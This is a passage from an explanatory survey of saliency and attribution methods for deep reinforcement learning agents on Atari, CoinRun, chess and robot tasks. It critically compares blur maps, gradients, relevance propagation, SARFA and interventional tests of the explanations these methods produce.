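Greydanus and colleagues support their preference for blurring with a visual comparison, in which the gradient maps look like scattered specks and the blur maps form smooth patches over objects such as the ball and paddle. Part of this difference comes from the procedure, because a soft mask 5 pixels wide can't produce isolated specks. A fairer comparison would smooth the gradient maps by the same amount. Greydanus and colleagues mention guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT as attempts to improve on gradients, but compare their method only with plain gradients.

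The two approaches are also more closely related than they look in the pictures. For a slight blur, the change in a logit is approximately the sum of each pixel's derivative times the change in that pixel. One can therefore approximate the blur score by multiplying each logit's gradient by the difference between the blurred and original frames, summing the products, and squaring each sum. This makes the score similar to gradient × input, with the blurred frame as the reference.

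Later comparisons also favour perturbation. In *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured how well one can reconstruct an agent's actions from different attributions. Perturbation methods did significantly better than the alternatives on a variety of Atari games. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) compares occlusion with Grad-CAM and integrated gradients for agents that control robot arms. The comparison favours occlusion, but on subjective grounds.

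### What the blur maps suggested

Greydanus and colleagues applied their method to actor-critic agents with an LSTM memory. Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. Watching the games, they had assumed that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But as the ball approached, the map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, and after the shot it highlighted only the ball. They concluded that the agent had memorised a winning sequence of moves, exploiting the fact that the opponent and ball always move in the same way.

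This interpretation may be right, but the method blurs only the current frame. The agent may have tracked the ball in earlier frames and kept its path in memory, in which case blurring the ball now would have little effect. An agent that had memorised a sequence and one that was predicting the ball's path could therefore produce the same map.

Researchers tried to measure the role of memory by shrinking the LSTM's stored values by 1% and recording the change in the policy. In Pong and Breakout, the change was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. They caution that any disturbance might have its largest effect then, so the result doesn't establish that memory matters more than the current frame at that moment.

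The maps helped Greydanus and colleagues investigate agents that played Ms. Pac-Man badly. The maps of several partly trained agents highlighted the corridors but not the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that when a ghost caught an agent, the reward was zero rather than negative. This could explain why the agents hadn't learned to avoid ghosts.

### Agents with planted hints

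Greydanus and colleagues also tested their method on agents whose strategy they knew. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame to encode the action that a strong expert agent rated best. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's choices, which these agents could do just by reading the hints. They trained control agents the same way but with random hint pixels, so those agents had to use the game itself.

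After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell by watching them play which ones could rely on the hint pixels. The blur maps showed a clear difference in all three games (Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders), with the hint pixels standing out for the agents that could use them.

This is stronger evidence than an appealing picture, because the correct answer was known and the control agents saw similar pixels that carried no information. An edge detector would highlight the hint pixels for both kinds of agent. But the test was easy because the hints were in a fixed place away from the action. It also doesn't show that blurring is better than using gradients, because Greydanus and colleagues don't report gradient maps for these agents.

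They also surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. The students watched videos of a hint-reading agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. Each time, they said which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Hint-reading agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

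The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. Several students said they changed their minds after seeing that the other agent mainly used "the green dots". With maps, 67.7% also named the hint pixels as that agent's main source of information.

The maps probably helped, but some of the improvement may have come from seeing the agents play again, because every student saw the videos without maps first and no comparison group watched the plain videos twice. Even with the maps, 13 of the 31 students didn't choose the sounder agent, although the planted flaw was about as visible as such a flaw can be.

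### Gradients, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM on two games

Rosynski and colleagues compared several backward methods on agents that play Breakout and Seaquest. They used four kinds of agent:

- a dueling DQN that receives four frames
- a dueling DQN with an attention mechanism and an LSTM
- an actor-critic agent that receives three frames
- an actor-critic agent with an LSTM

The two agents without an LSTM played both games, and the other two played only Seaquest.

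Rosynski and colleagues judged the maps by eye, partly by how "stable" they were. A stable map highlights a feature in most frames of a video, while an unstable one highlights it in only every fourth or fifth frame, or less often. Plain gradients were so noisy that the researchers considered them poorly suited to debugging. Guided backpropagation gave the clearest and most stable maps overall and showed most of the objects in both games.

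Stability makes a saliency map easier to follow, but it doesn't measure faithfulness. An edge detector would be stable because it would outline the same fish in every frame, regardless of what the agent had learned. A faithful map may need to change abruptly, since an object can suddenly become important.

Rosynski and colleagues applied Grad-CAM mainly to the first convolutional layer, where it worked best, rather than to the last, as is usual for photographs. In Seaquest, it missed the oxygen bar and the collected divers, both of which guided backpropagation showed. This is possibly because first-layer filters respond to simple patterns that occur all over the screen, so a single weight per feature map can't pick out a small display at the edge. Grad-CAM maps were also often inverted, with dark objects and bright surroundings. This made Guided Grad-CAM unreliable, because multiplying the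 guided backpropagation map by an inverted Grad-CAM map removed the objects.

The gradients of the actors that received three frames were too small to see, so the researchers multiplied the Breakout gradients by 250 for display. They don't discuss the cause. If they took gradients of the action probabilities rather than the logits, a confident policy would make the gradients small, as a confident classifier does.

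### Finding errors in the code

In the most practical result, guided backpropagation helped Rosynski and colleagues find two programming errors that their agent's score alone would not have revealed. While they were developing the agent with attention, one version scored more than 3,000 points in Seaquest, about as many as an existing design. They then made separate maps for its value and advantage streams. The gradients in the value stream were strong but chaotic, and only the advantage stream seemed to have learned anything. In the value stream, they found a layer with the wrong connection and a mistake in the step that merges the streams.

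This use of a saliency map doesn't require every pixel's score to be accurate. The map only had to look wrong enough for someone to inspect the code, and that inspection confirmed the problem. Plain gradients of the same stream might have raised the same suspicion, but Rosynski and colleagues don't say whether they tried them.

Their claim about early training is weaker. They developed G1Grad-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that drops negative gradients as guided backpropagation does, and recommend it as an early sign of learning. In the attention agent, it highlighted fish and the submarine after only 325 episodes, whereas the rewards didn't show learning until about episode 1,500. But a method that drops negative signals can make objects visible even in a network with random weights, and they don't show a map from before training for comparison. G1Grad-CAM also showed nothing useful for the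 fully trained agent, which suggests that bright objects are a poor measure of what an agent has learned.

### Did they refute the edge-detector criticism?

Rosynski and colleagues conclude that two earlier criticisms of guided backpropagation don't seem to apply to reinforcement learning. One is Adebayo and colleagues' finding that its maps behave like the output of an edge detector. Rosynski and colleagues attribute the other, that the method is unsuitable for visualising agents, to Greydanus and colleagues. But Greydanus and colleagues criticised plain gradients and listed guided backpropagation among the attempts to improve on them.

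Adebayo and colleagues based their criticism on randomisation tests, and Rosynski and colleagues report no such test. Their closest comparison is between the attention agent after 325 episodes and after more than 5,300. The early agent had already trained for about 250,000 steps, so its weights weren't random. Every layer also changed between the two versions, so the comparison can't show whether the map depends on the upper layers in particular, a test that guided backpropagation failed on image classifiers.

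The claim is harder to judge on Atari games because their screens show a few sharply drawn objects on a plain background, and those objects are usually what matters. An edge detector would therefore also highlight the ball, the paddle and the fish.

Their best evidence comes from a Seaquest agent that stayed at one depth and shot only to the left or right. Its guided map showed strong gradients around a fish near that depth and hardly any around fish above or below it. An edge detector would have outlined all the fish. Convolutional filters are the same at every height, so if the fish look alike, the difference probably comes from later layers, or perhaps from the fish's surroundings. This suggests guided maps can reflect more of an agent than a simple edge detector would. But this interpretation relies on selected frames, and Rosynski and colleagues also saw the pattern in a plain gradient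 map of a similar agent.

They also didn't show that the maps depend on the chosen action, which corresponds to the class in an image classifier. They looked for this dependence in Grad-CAM and G1Grad-CAM and found no visible relationship between the highlighted objects and the action. They suggest modifying guided backpropagation to distinguish between actions, which implies that their version doesn't do so adequately. Their results therefore support guided backpropagation as a debugging aid but don't refute the criticism. A direct test would randomise the layers after the convolutions and check whether the guided map changes.

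### Relevance propagation in Pinball and Breakout

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used relevance propagation to look for unexpected strategies in networks that perform well. One of these networks was an agent that played Atari Pinball far better than human players. After long training, its relevance maps concentrated on a few pixels around high-scoring switches and no longer highlighted the flippers, which a human player needs to keep the ball in play.

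Lapuschkin and colleagues then examined the games that produced these maps. The agent moved the ball near a switch without using the flippers, then repeatedly nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch and scored indefinitely. A real pinball machine would end the turn after a few strong nudges, but the agent had learned to stay below the video game's limit. The researchers used the maps to find the strategy and the recordings to confirm it, so their conclusion doesn't depend on the maps alone.

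They also measured how relevance changed while agents learned Breakout. For each object, they calculated

relative relevance = average relevance of the object's pixels / average relevance of all pixels in the frame

An object's relative relevance is the average relevance of its pixels divided by the average for the whole frame. If the paddle's pixels average 0.6 and the frame averages 0.2, the paddle's relative relevance is 3. Dividing by the frame's average makes agents at different stages comparable, even if the later ones produce larger outputs. Over six training runs, the ball became important first and then the paddle. Later, relevance shifted to the corners, where the agent had learned to dig a tunnel through the bricks and bounce the ball behind them. Measuring six runs leaves less room for selective reading than choosing a few frames, but it still assumes that relevance propagation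 scores the objects correctly.

### Integrated gradients in CoinRun

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, combined attribution with changes to the network. Their agent played CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels in which the player has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies, buzzsaws and chasms. To avoid explaining several frames at once, they used a network without memory, which receives one 64-by-64 image. Two small squares in the corner of the image show the agent's speed.

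They explained the value output, which in this game is roughly the time-discounted probability that the agent will reach the coin. They applied integrated gradients to the activations of the third of five convolutional layers rather than to the pixels, using a reference of zero and ten steps. Positive attributions mark activations that raise the value output, and negative ones mark activations that lower it. They then grouped channels that often contribute together into a few features, and labelled each feature by looking at the game images that activated it most. The labels included coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

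The attributions explained some strange changes in the value. It once rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. Another time, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the agent's crouching figure for a buzzsaw.

To check the labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the next layer's weights so that it ignored one feature. For a feature with direction v among the channels, they multiplied the weights by

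P = I − v·vᵀ / ‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix. This removes the part of the activations that points along v and leaves the rest unchanged. They then ran each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused it to fail.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
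| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Each edit mainly increased the failures it was meant to cause. The rise in collisions with enemies moving right may be due to enemies turning round. These results are strong evidence that the features detect what their labels describe and that the agent uses them. But when Hilton and colleagues made buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent hit them in 32.20% of levels, far more often than the edited agent hit visible ones. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which the explanation missed.

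The edits test the features rather than the individual attribution scores, some of which were puzzling. A buzzsaw feature had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution right next to it. Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlated features are responsible. If coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level, a network could raise its value estimate by 1% for each, or raise it by 3% for the coin and lower it by 1% for the wall. The total would be 2% either way, but in the second case the wall would have negative attribution.

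Hilton and colleagues also found that features were much easier to interpret in agents trained on many different levels. An agent trained on only 100 levels seemed to memorise how long each level took and to use irrelevant background objects to keep track. If this holds for other games, attribution may be harder to interpret in agents trained on Atari games, whose screens vary much less. The researchers consider the link between varied training and interpretable features highly unproven.

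### DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP on agents

Researchers appear to have rarely used DeepLIFT on agents that take images as input. Most examples of DeepLIFT and related methods involve agents that receive a list of measurements. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* (2024) describes DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP in the context of agents that schedule production, and lists the need to choose a reference as a limitation of both. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites work that applied SHAP, the family of Shapley-based methods that includes DeepSHAP, to emergency control of power systems. When the input is a list of measurements, a typical set of readings can serve as the reference.

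Choosing a reference is harder for a game screen. A black frame isn't necessarily neutral for a DQN, because the algorithm fills the missing frames at the start of a game with zeros. A black reference may resemble the start of a game, and Zahavy and colleagues found that DQNs assign wrong values to such states. In the robot-arm study, the average input worked better than a black image as the reference for integrated gradients. An average Atari frame would keep the walls and blur away the moving objects, so DeepLIFT would give most of the credit to whatever moves. That may be useful for studying how the agent responds to the ball, but the walls would get almost no credit even if the agent relied on them to predict a bounce.

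## Testing explanations of agents against interventions

In Breakout, strong agents often dig a tunnel through the bricks, as did the agents that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied. A saliency map of such an agent may be bright around the tunnel, but this supports only the claim that changing those pixels would change the agent's output. It doesn't show that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, which would require the network to detect tunnels wherever they are and move the paddle to send the ball into them.

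The same bright spot could appear if the network responded only to missing bricks in the one place where it usually digs. Convolutional layers treat all positions alike, but the fully connected layer after them has separate weights for each position, so a network can easily learn this. To tell the two explanations apart, one has to put a tunnel somewhere else. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen mirrored the brick wall in a Breakout frame so that the tunnel moved to the other side. The saliency around the tunnel changed in both pattern and strength, even when they also mirrored the ball and paddle.

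### How often researchers test their claims

Atrey and colleagues also surveyed 90 papers that cite the original descriptions of four kinds of saliency map for agents. They collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 of these papers.

| Kind of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with further experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (Jacobian) | 21 | 19 | 0 |
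| Blurring part of the frame | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Hiding a whole object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention built into the network | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

All 46 claims treat the bright regions as what the agent is focusing on. Only three (7%) come with further evidence, and none of these relies on gradient maps. The sample is uneven, however, because one 2018 paper by Yang and colleagues supplied 17 of the 21 gradient claims.

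Two of the three tests were useful and took little effort. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet next to the path. The agent left the pellet there and carried on as in training. They also turned a triangular formation of ships upside down in Space Invaders. The agent still shot from the left, as before, and failed to clear the ships.

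Atrey and colleagues complain that some claims can't be tested. Their example is Zahavy and colleagues' statement that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, since it is unclear what observation would disprove this. A more precise version could be tested by replacing divers with enemies at the same positions and checking whether the agent shoots at both equally often.

### Turning a claim into a test

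To make claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend writing them in a fixed form:

{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

For the tunnel, X is the bricks, R is the ability to identify a partly finished tunnel, and B is moving the paddle to hit the ball towards it. The next step is to change the game while keeping the concept the same. If the agent has learned the concept, its saliency should stay roughly the same.

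They distinguish three kinds of change:

- A distortion changes pixels but not the state of the game. Blurring and grey squares are distortions, so the changes used to make saliency maps usually don't correspond to anything that can happen in the game.
- A semantics-preserving change alters the game state but keeps the concept, as when one mirrors the wall.
- A "fat-hand" change also alters the concept by accident. Moving the player to a new position may change its distance from every enemy, for example.

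The researchers made their changes in Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets the user set the position of each object. They trained actor-critic agents without memory on Breakout and Amidar, and measured an object's saliency by averaging the saliency map over a box around it. They tested three kinds of map: input gradients, Greydanus and colleagues' blur maps, and object maps, which cover a whole object with the background colour. They didn't test guided backpropagation or DeepLIFT.

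### Three case studies

The first case study tested the tunnel hypothesis by shifting the bricks sideways. The tunnel became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right. The paddle was on the right, which could have explained the difference, so the researchers also moved the paddle and ball to the far left, but the saliency still depended on the tunnel's location. This counts against the claim that the agent recognises tunnels in general. It leaves open whether the agent aims at tunnels in their usual place, because the researchers measured only saliency, not where the agent sent the ball.

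The second concerned Amidar, in which the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The score display was often as salient as the player, which suggested that the agent used the score as a guide to its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and compared the first 1,000 steps with normal play, using 50 samples:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
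- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at a number from 0 to 200 for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and lowered it by 1 to 20 at every step.

The changes reduced rewards by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its normal course. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27 for object maps and between −0.10 and −0.02 for blur maps. For gradient maps, the reported values were between 0.26 and 0.29.

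Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency doesn't determine behaviour. But the experiment partly supports the maps. Changing the displayed score made the agent play worse, so the agent depended on the display, as its brightness in the maps suggested. The maps did not show how the agent used the score or which changes would harm its play most.

In the third case study, enemies near the player seemed brighter than distant ones, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot and avoid nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues measured the correlation between distance and saliency over 1,000 frames, then moved the enemies closer or farther away. With object maps, the correlations in normal play were weak and differed in sign from one enemy to another. After the enemies were moved, the correlations were all between −0.07 and 0.04.

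The blur maps better illustrate why the intervention matters. In normal play, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when close, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers set the distances themselves, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. Something else that varies with distance in normal play, such as position on the board, may have produced the original pattern.

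Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, but not as explanations. However, when saliency changes but should stay the same, their tests don't show whether the agent hasn't learned the concept or the map doesn't represent the agent accurately. Measuring the agent's actions after each intervention would avoid this ambiguity.

### A score for the chosen action

Some maps mislead because they explain the wrong quantity. Greydanus and colleagues' blur score, for example, combines the changes for all actions. Puri and colleagues show the effect in a chess position where the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but earlier methods mark it as important because removing it would make almost every move worse for White.

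Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), removes one piece at a time and asks two questions about each removal. To measure whether the removal affects the chosen action â specifically, it converts the Q-values into relative scores with a softmax and takes the fall in the score of â:

P(s, â) = exp(Q(s, â)) / Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

Here s is the original position and s′ the position without the piece. If every Q-value changes by the same amount, Δp is zero.

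To measure whether the removal mainly affects other actions, SARFA applies a softmax to all the actions except â, before and after the removal. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, compares the results. SARFA turns it into a similarity K and combines K with Δp:

K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

This is the harmonic mean, which is low if either K or Δp is low.

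Suppose three moves have Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and the agent plays the first. The table compares SARFA with the blur method's formula and with the fall in the chosen move's Q-value, which Iyer and colleagues use for object maps.

| Effect of removing the piece | New Q-values | Half the summed squared changes | Fall in chosen Q-value | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All moves become worse | 1, 0, −1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
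| Only the chosen move becomes worse | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.62 |
| A rival move becomes much better | 2, 1, 3 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.48 |

SARFA gives the first piece no credit, as intended. It still gives the third piece a fairly high score, although Puri and colleagues want to exclude pieces that matter only to other moves. Their aim is debatable here, because a piece that prevents a rival move from being better helps explain why the agent chose the first move over the rival.

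SARFA's scores also depend on the scale of the Q-values. In the Seaquest figures from the previous section, the Q-values of the best two actions differed by only about 0.04 on average, so a softmax would give the two actions almost equal probability. Multiplying all rewards by 100 would change the scores considerably without changing which action is best.

### The chess evaluation

To test whether the maps help people, Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000. The players saw each puzzle either without a map or with one of three kinds of map.

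| | No map | SARFA | Greydanus and colleagues' method | Iyer and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 56.67% | 72.41% | 40.84% | 24.60% |
| Average time | 77.53 s | 67.02 s | 70.95 s | 102.26 s |

SARFA helped, while the other maps seem to have done harm. (The paper's text describes the maps from Iyer and colleagues' method as slightly better than no map, which contradicts these figures.)

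In another test, three experts with ratings above 2200 marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles that each had one correct move. SARFA matched the majority view of the experts more closely than the other two methods. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.92, meaning a piece the experts considered important outranked one they didn't about 92% of the time. Removing a random unimportant piece left this figure unchanged.

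Both tests measure whether a map highlights what a good chess player would consider important. That makes SARFA useful for teaching chess, but a program could find the right move for reasons no expert would list, and a faithful map would then score badly. The difference between a program's reasons and an expert's is especially clear with Stockfish, because the version tested searches through possible moves and evaluates positions by hand-written rules. Gradient methods can't explain Stockfish because it isn't a differentiable network.

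Puri and colleagues acknowledge further limitations. SARFA can't show that an empty square matters, because there is nothing on it to remove. Like occlusion, it can also miss joint effects, because it scores pieces one at a time.

### Five perturbation methods on four games

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, measured faithfulness to the agent instead of agreement with people. They trained DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and took 1,000 states from each game. They compared five methods:

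- occlusion with coloured squares
- Greydanus and colleagues' blur method
- SARFA
- RISE, which covers the frame with many random masks and averages the results
- LIME, which divides the frame into regions and fits a simple model to the effects of removing them

Huber and colleagues first randomised the agents' weights layer by layer, starting with the output layer, as in the tests on image classifiers. Most of the maps changed clearly, but the blur maps changed little when only the output layer was random. To find out why, they tried two modifications. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference. Scoring only the change in the chosen action's Q-value, rather than the changes in all the Q-values, made the maps much more sensitive to the output layer. This supports Puri and colleagues' objection without relying on anyone's opinion of how the maps look.

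Huber and colleagues then ran a removal test in reverse. They started with a fully perturbed frame, either black or random noise, and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, beginning with those the map ranked highest. If the map is good, uncovering pixels in this order should restore the agent's output quickly, giving a large area under the curve of output against pixels uncovered. They measured the Q-value and the advantage of the originally chosen action. They used the Q-value to represent the value of the state, although it also includes the advantage.

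The table gives the average results for Ms. Pac-Man. Q-values and advantages use different scales, so only the numbers within a row are comparable.

| Output and starting frame | Black occlusion | Blur | SARFA with black circles | RISE | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Q-value, noise | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
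| Advantage, noise | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

Occlusion did best on the Q-value and SARFA on the advantage, but only with a black starting frame. Starting from noise, both did worse than a random map. When Huber and colleagues switched occlusion to grey squares, its Q-value result rose from 0.54 to 2.98 with noise but fell from 3.08 to 0.32 with black. SARFA showed a similar reversal when it used blur.

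They conclude from these results that the choice of method should depend on two factors. The first is whether the user wants to explain the state's value or the choice of action. They recommend SARFA for actions, and occlusion or RISE for the state's value. The second is which kind of change to the image is meaningful for the application, because each map mainly shows how the agent responds to the kind of change that produced it.

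The ranking is less certain than the recommendation. Breakout was an exception, where LIME did best on most measures. Huber and colleagues also tuned each method's settings to do well on the same insertion test, using only ten game states. Black is close to the background colour of most Atari games, so uncovering pixels on a black frame closely resembles the procedure that produced the black-occlusion maps.

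The benchmark includes no gradient method, so it can't show how input gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepLIFT would compare with these five. Huber and colleagues describe most of their randomisation results as comparable to those of the best gradient methods on image classifiers, but the networks and images were different. Sarpong and Commey count guided backpropagation's insensitivity to random weights among the strongest criticisms of the method, but the evidence for it also comes from classifiers.

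The two factors also apply to gradient methods, because they define the question being asked, whichever technique is used to answer it. Computing a gradient also requires choosing between the Q-value and the advantage, and DeepLIFT's reference plays the same role as the colour of the occluding square.

### Tracking saliency during training

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) measures how the importance of whole objects changes while agents learn, instead of interpreting selected frames. The study mainly used relevance propagation because it gives sharper maps than gradients and needs less computation than perturbation. In the study's version of Pong, gradients, SmoothGrad and blur maps all put more than 60% of their saliency on the background, while relevance propagation put most of its saliency on the objects.

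Sharpness isn't evidence of faithfulness, however. For the game agents, they used the positive-only rule (α = 1, β = 0), so their repetitions with other methods are especially important. Sixt and colleagues found that under this rule the backward signal loses nearly all information about its starting point.

They summarise the maps in what they call a hierarchical attention profile, computed as follows:

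1. Take 50 frames in which every object is visible and none overlap, and label each object's pixels. Use the same frames throughout training.
2. Propagate relevance from the output to the last hidden layer, and keep the units that account for 90% of it.
3. Propagate relevance from each of these units to the pixels, and add up the relevance that falls on each object.
4. Weight these sums by the units' own relevance, add them up and average over the frames.

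For an object o, this gives

h(o) = (1/50) · Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(x)

where Rₖ(x) is the relevance of hidden unit k for frame x, and Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(x) is the part of that unit's relevance that falls on the object. Since the frames never change, a change in the profile must come from the network's weights, which an edge detector couldn't produce. But the formula adds up pixels rather than averaging them, so large objects have an advantage. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in Pong, its share was already larger before training began.

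### Do interventions support the profiles?

Beylier and colleagues compared four learning algorithms on the games Huber and colleagues used, with Pong replacing Frostbite. A2C and PPO are actor-critic methods, while DQN and QR-DQN learn estimates of future reward and reuse stored experience. In Breakout, all the agents first shifted attention from the bricks and score to the ball and paddle, before their performance improved much. Later, the bricks' share of attention rose to about 60% in DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed at about 20% in A2C and PPO agents. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached scores of about 400, so comparing scores alone would not have shown this difference.

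The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward:

Δr = (reward after the change − normal reward) / normal reward

Δr approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN, an almost complete failure, but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any agent. The profile predicted which agents would fail, and the experiment measured their play rather than their saliency. Most of the claims in Atrey and colleagues' survey lack this kind of evidence.

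They also varied the amount of stored experience. With stores of 100,000 or 1,000,000 steps, the bricks' share rose from about 25% to about 60%, and DQN agents with smaller stores coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

The other two experiments are less conclusive. In a version of Pong with two balls, agents gave more relevance to the ball that earned them more reward, and in 100 trials where they could reach only one ball, they usually went for that one. But the reward could have caused both the relevance profile and the preference, so their agreement doesn't show that the profile explains the network's choices. Agents trained with an unrewarded second ball still gave it some relevance and sometimes went for it, which is more informative.

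The last experiment used a simulated arm that had to press one of four buttons. Agents trained with fixed buttons relied mainly on signals about the arm's own position and movement. When the researchers moved the buttons during training, new agents gave the buttons significantly more relevance (p = 0.009, with ten agents in each group). These agents also scored far lower, −4.5 on average against 76.4, so the groups differed in skill as well as in training. A direct test would move the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones.

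Beylier and colleagues repeated the main analyses with gradients, SmoothGrad and blur maps. All three showed that DQN and QR-DQN relied strongly on bricks, though SmoothGrad also raised the bricks' share for A2C and PPO. For the button result, gradients showed a difference in the same direction, but it wasn't statistically conclusive. Noisy gradient maps can therefore still give useful information when summed over objects and averaged over many frames. These gradients started from the last hidden layer rather than from an action's score, so they show which objects the network represents strongly but not which action each object makes more likely.

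### Work from 2026

The choice between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients also arises when researchers use explanations to guide training. *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers both for agents that act on images, and cites two advantages of DeepLIFT, that it needs less computation and that it resists saturation. Integrated gradients also gives credit to saturated inputs, so only the lower computation distinguishes DeepLIFT from it. Neither advantage shows that DeepLIFT's maps describe an agent more accurately.

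In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rebuilt the Atari console as a program that gradients can pass through, so that explanations can be checked against a known answer. Their two versions exactly reproduce a standard emulator's memory contents and screens on all 64 games they support. The console's logic consists of discrete steps with no useful derivative, so they replace each step with a smooth approximation during the backward pass only. They can then trace a pixel back to the memory or joystick input that produced it and compare the attribution with the console's actual mechanism.

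The game console is a complex system whose every operation researchers know, but a network trained to play on it would be as opaque as any other network. A method that correctly explains how the joystick moves a sprite could therefore still be wrong about why an agent moved the joystick.
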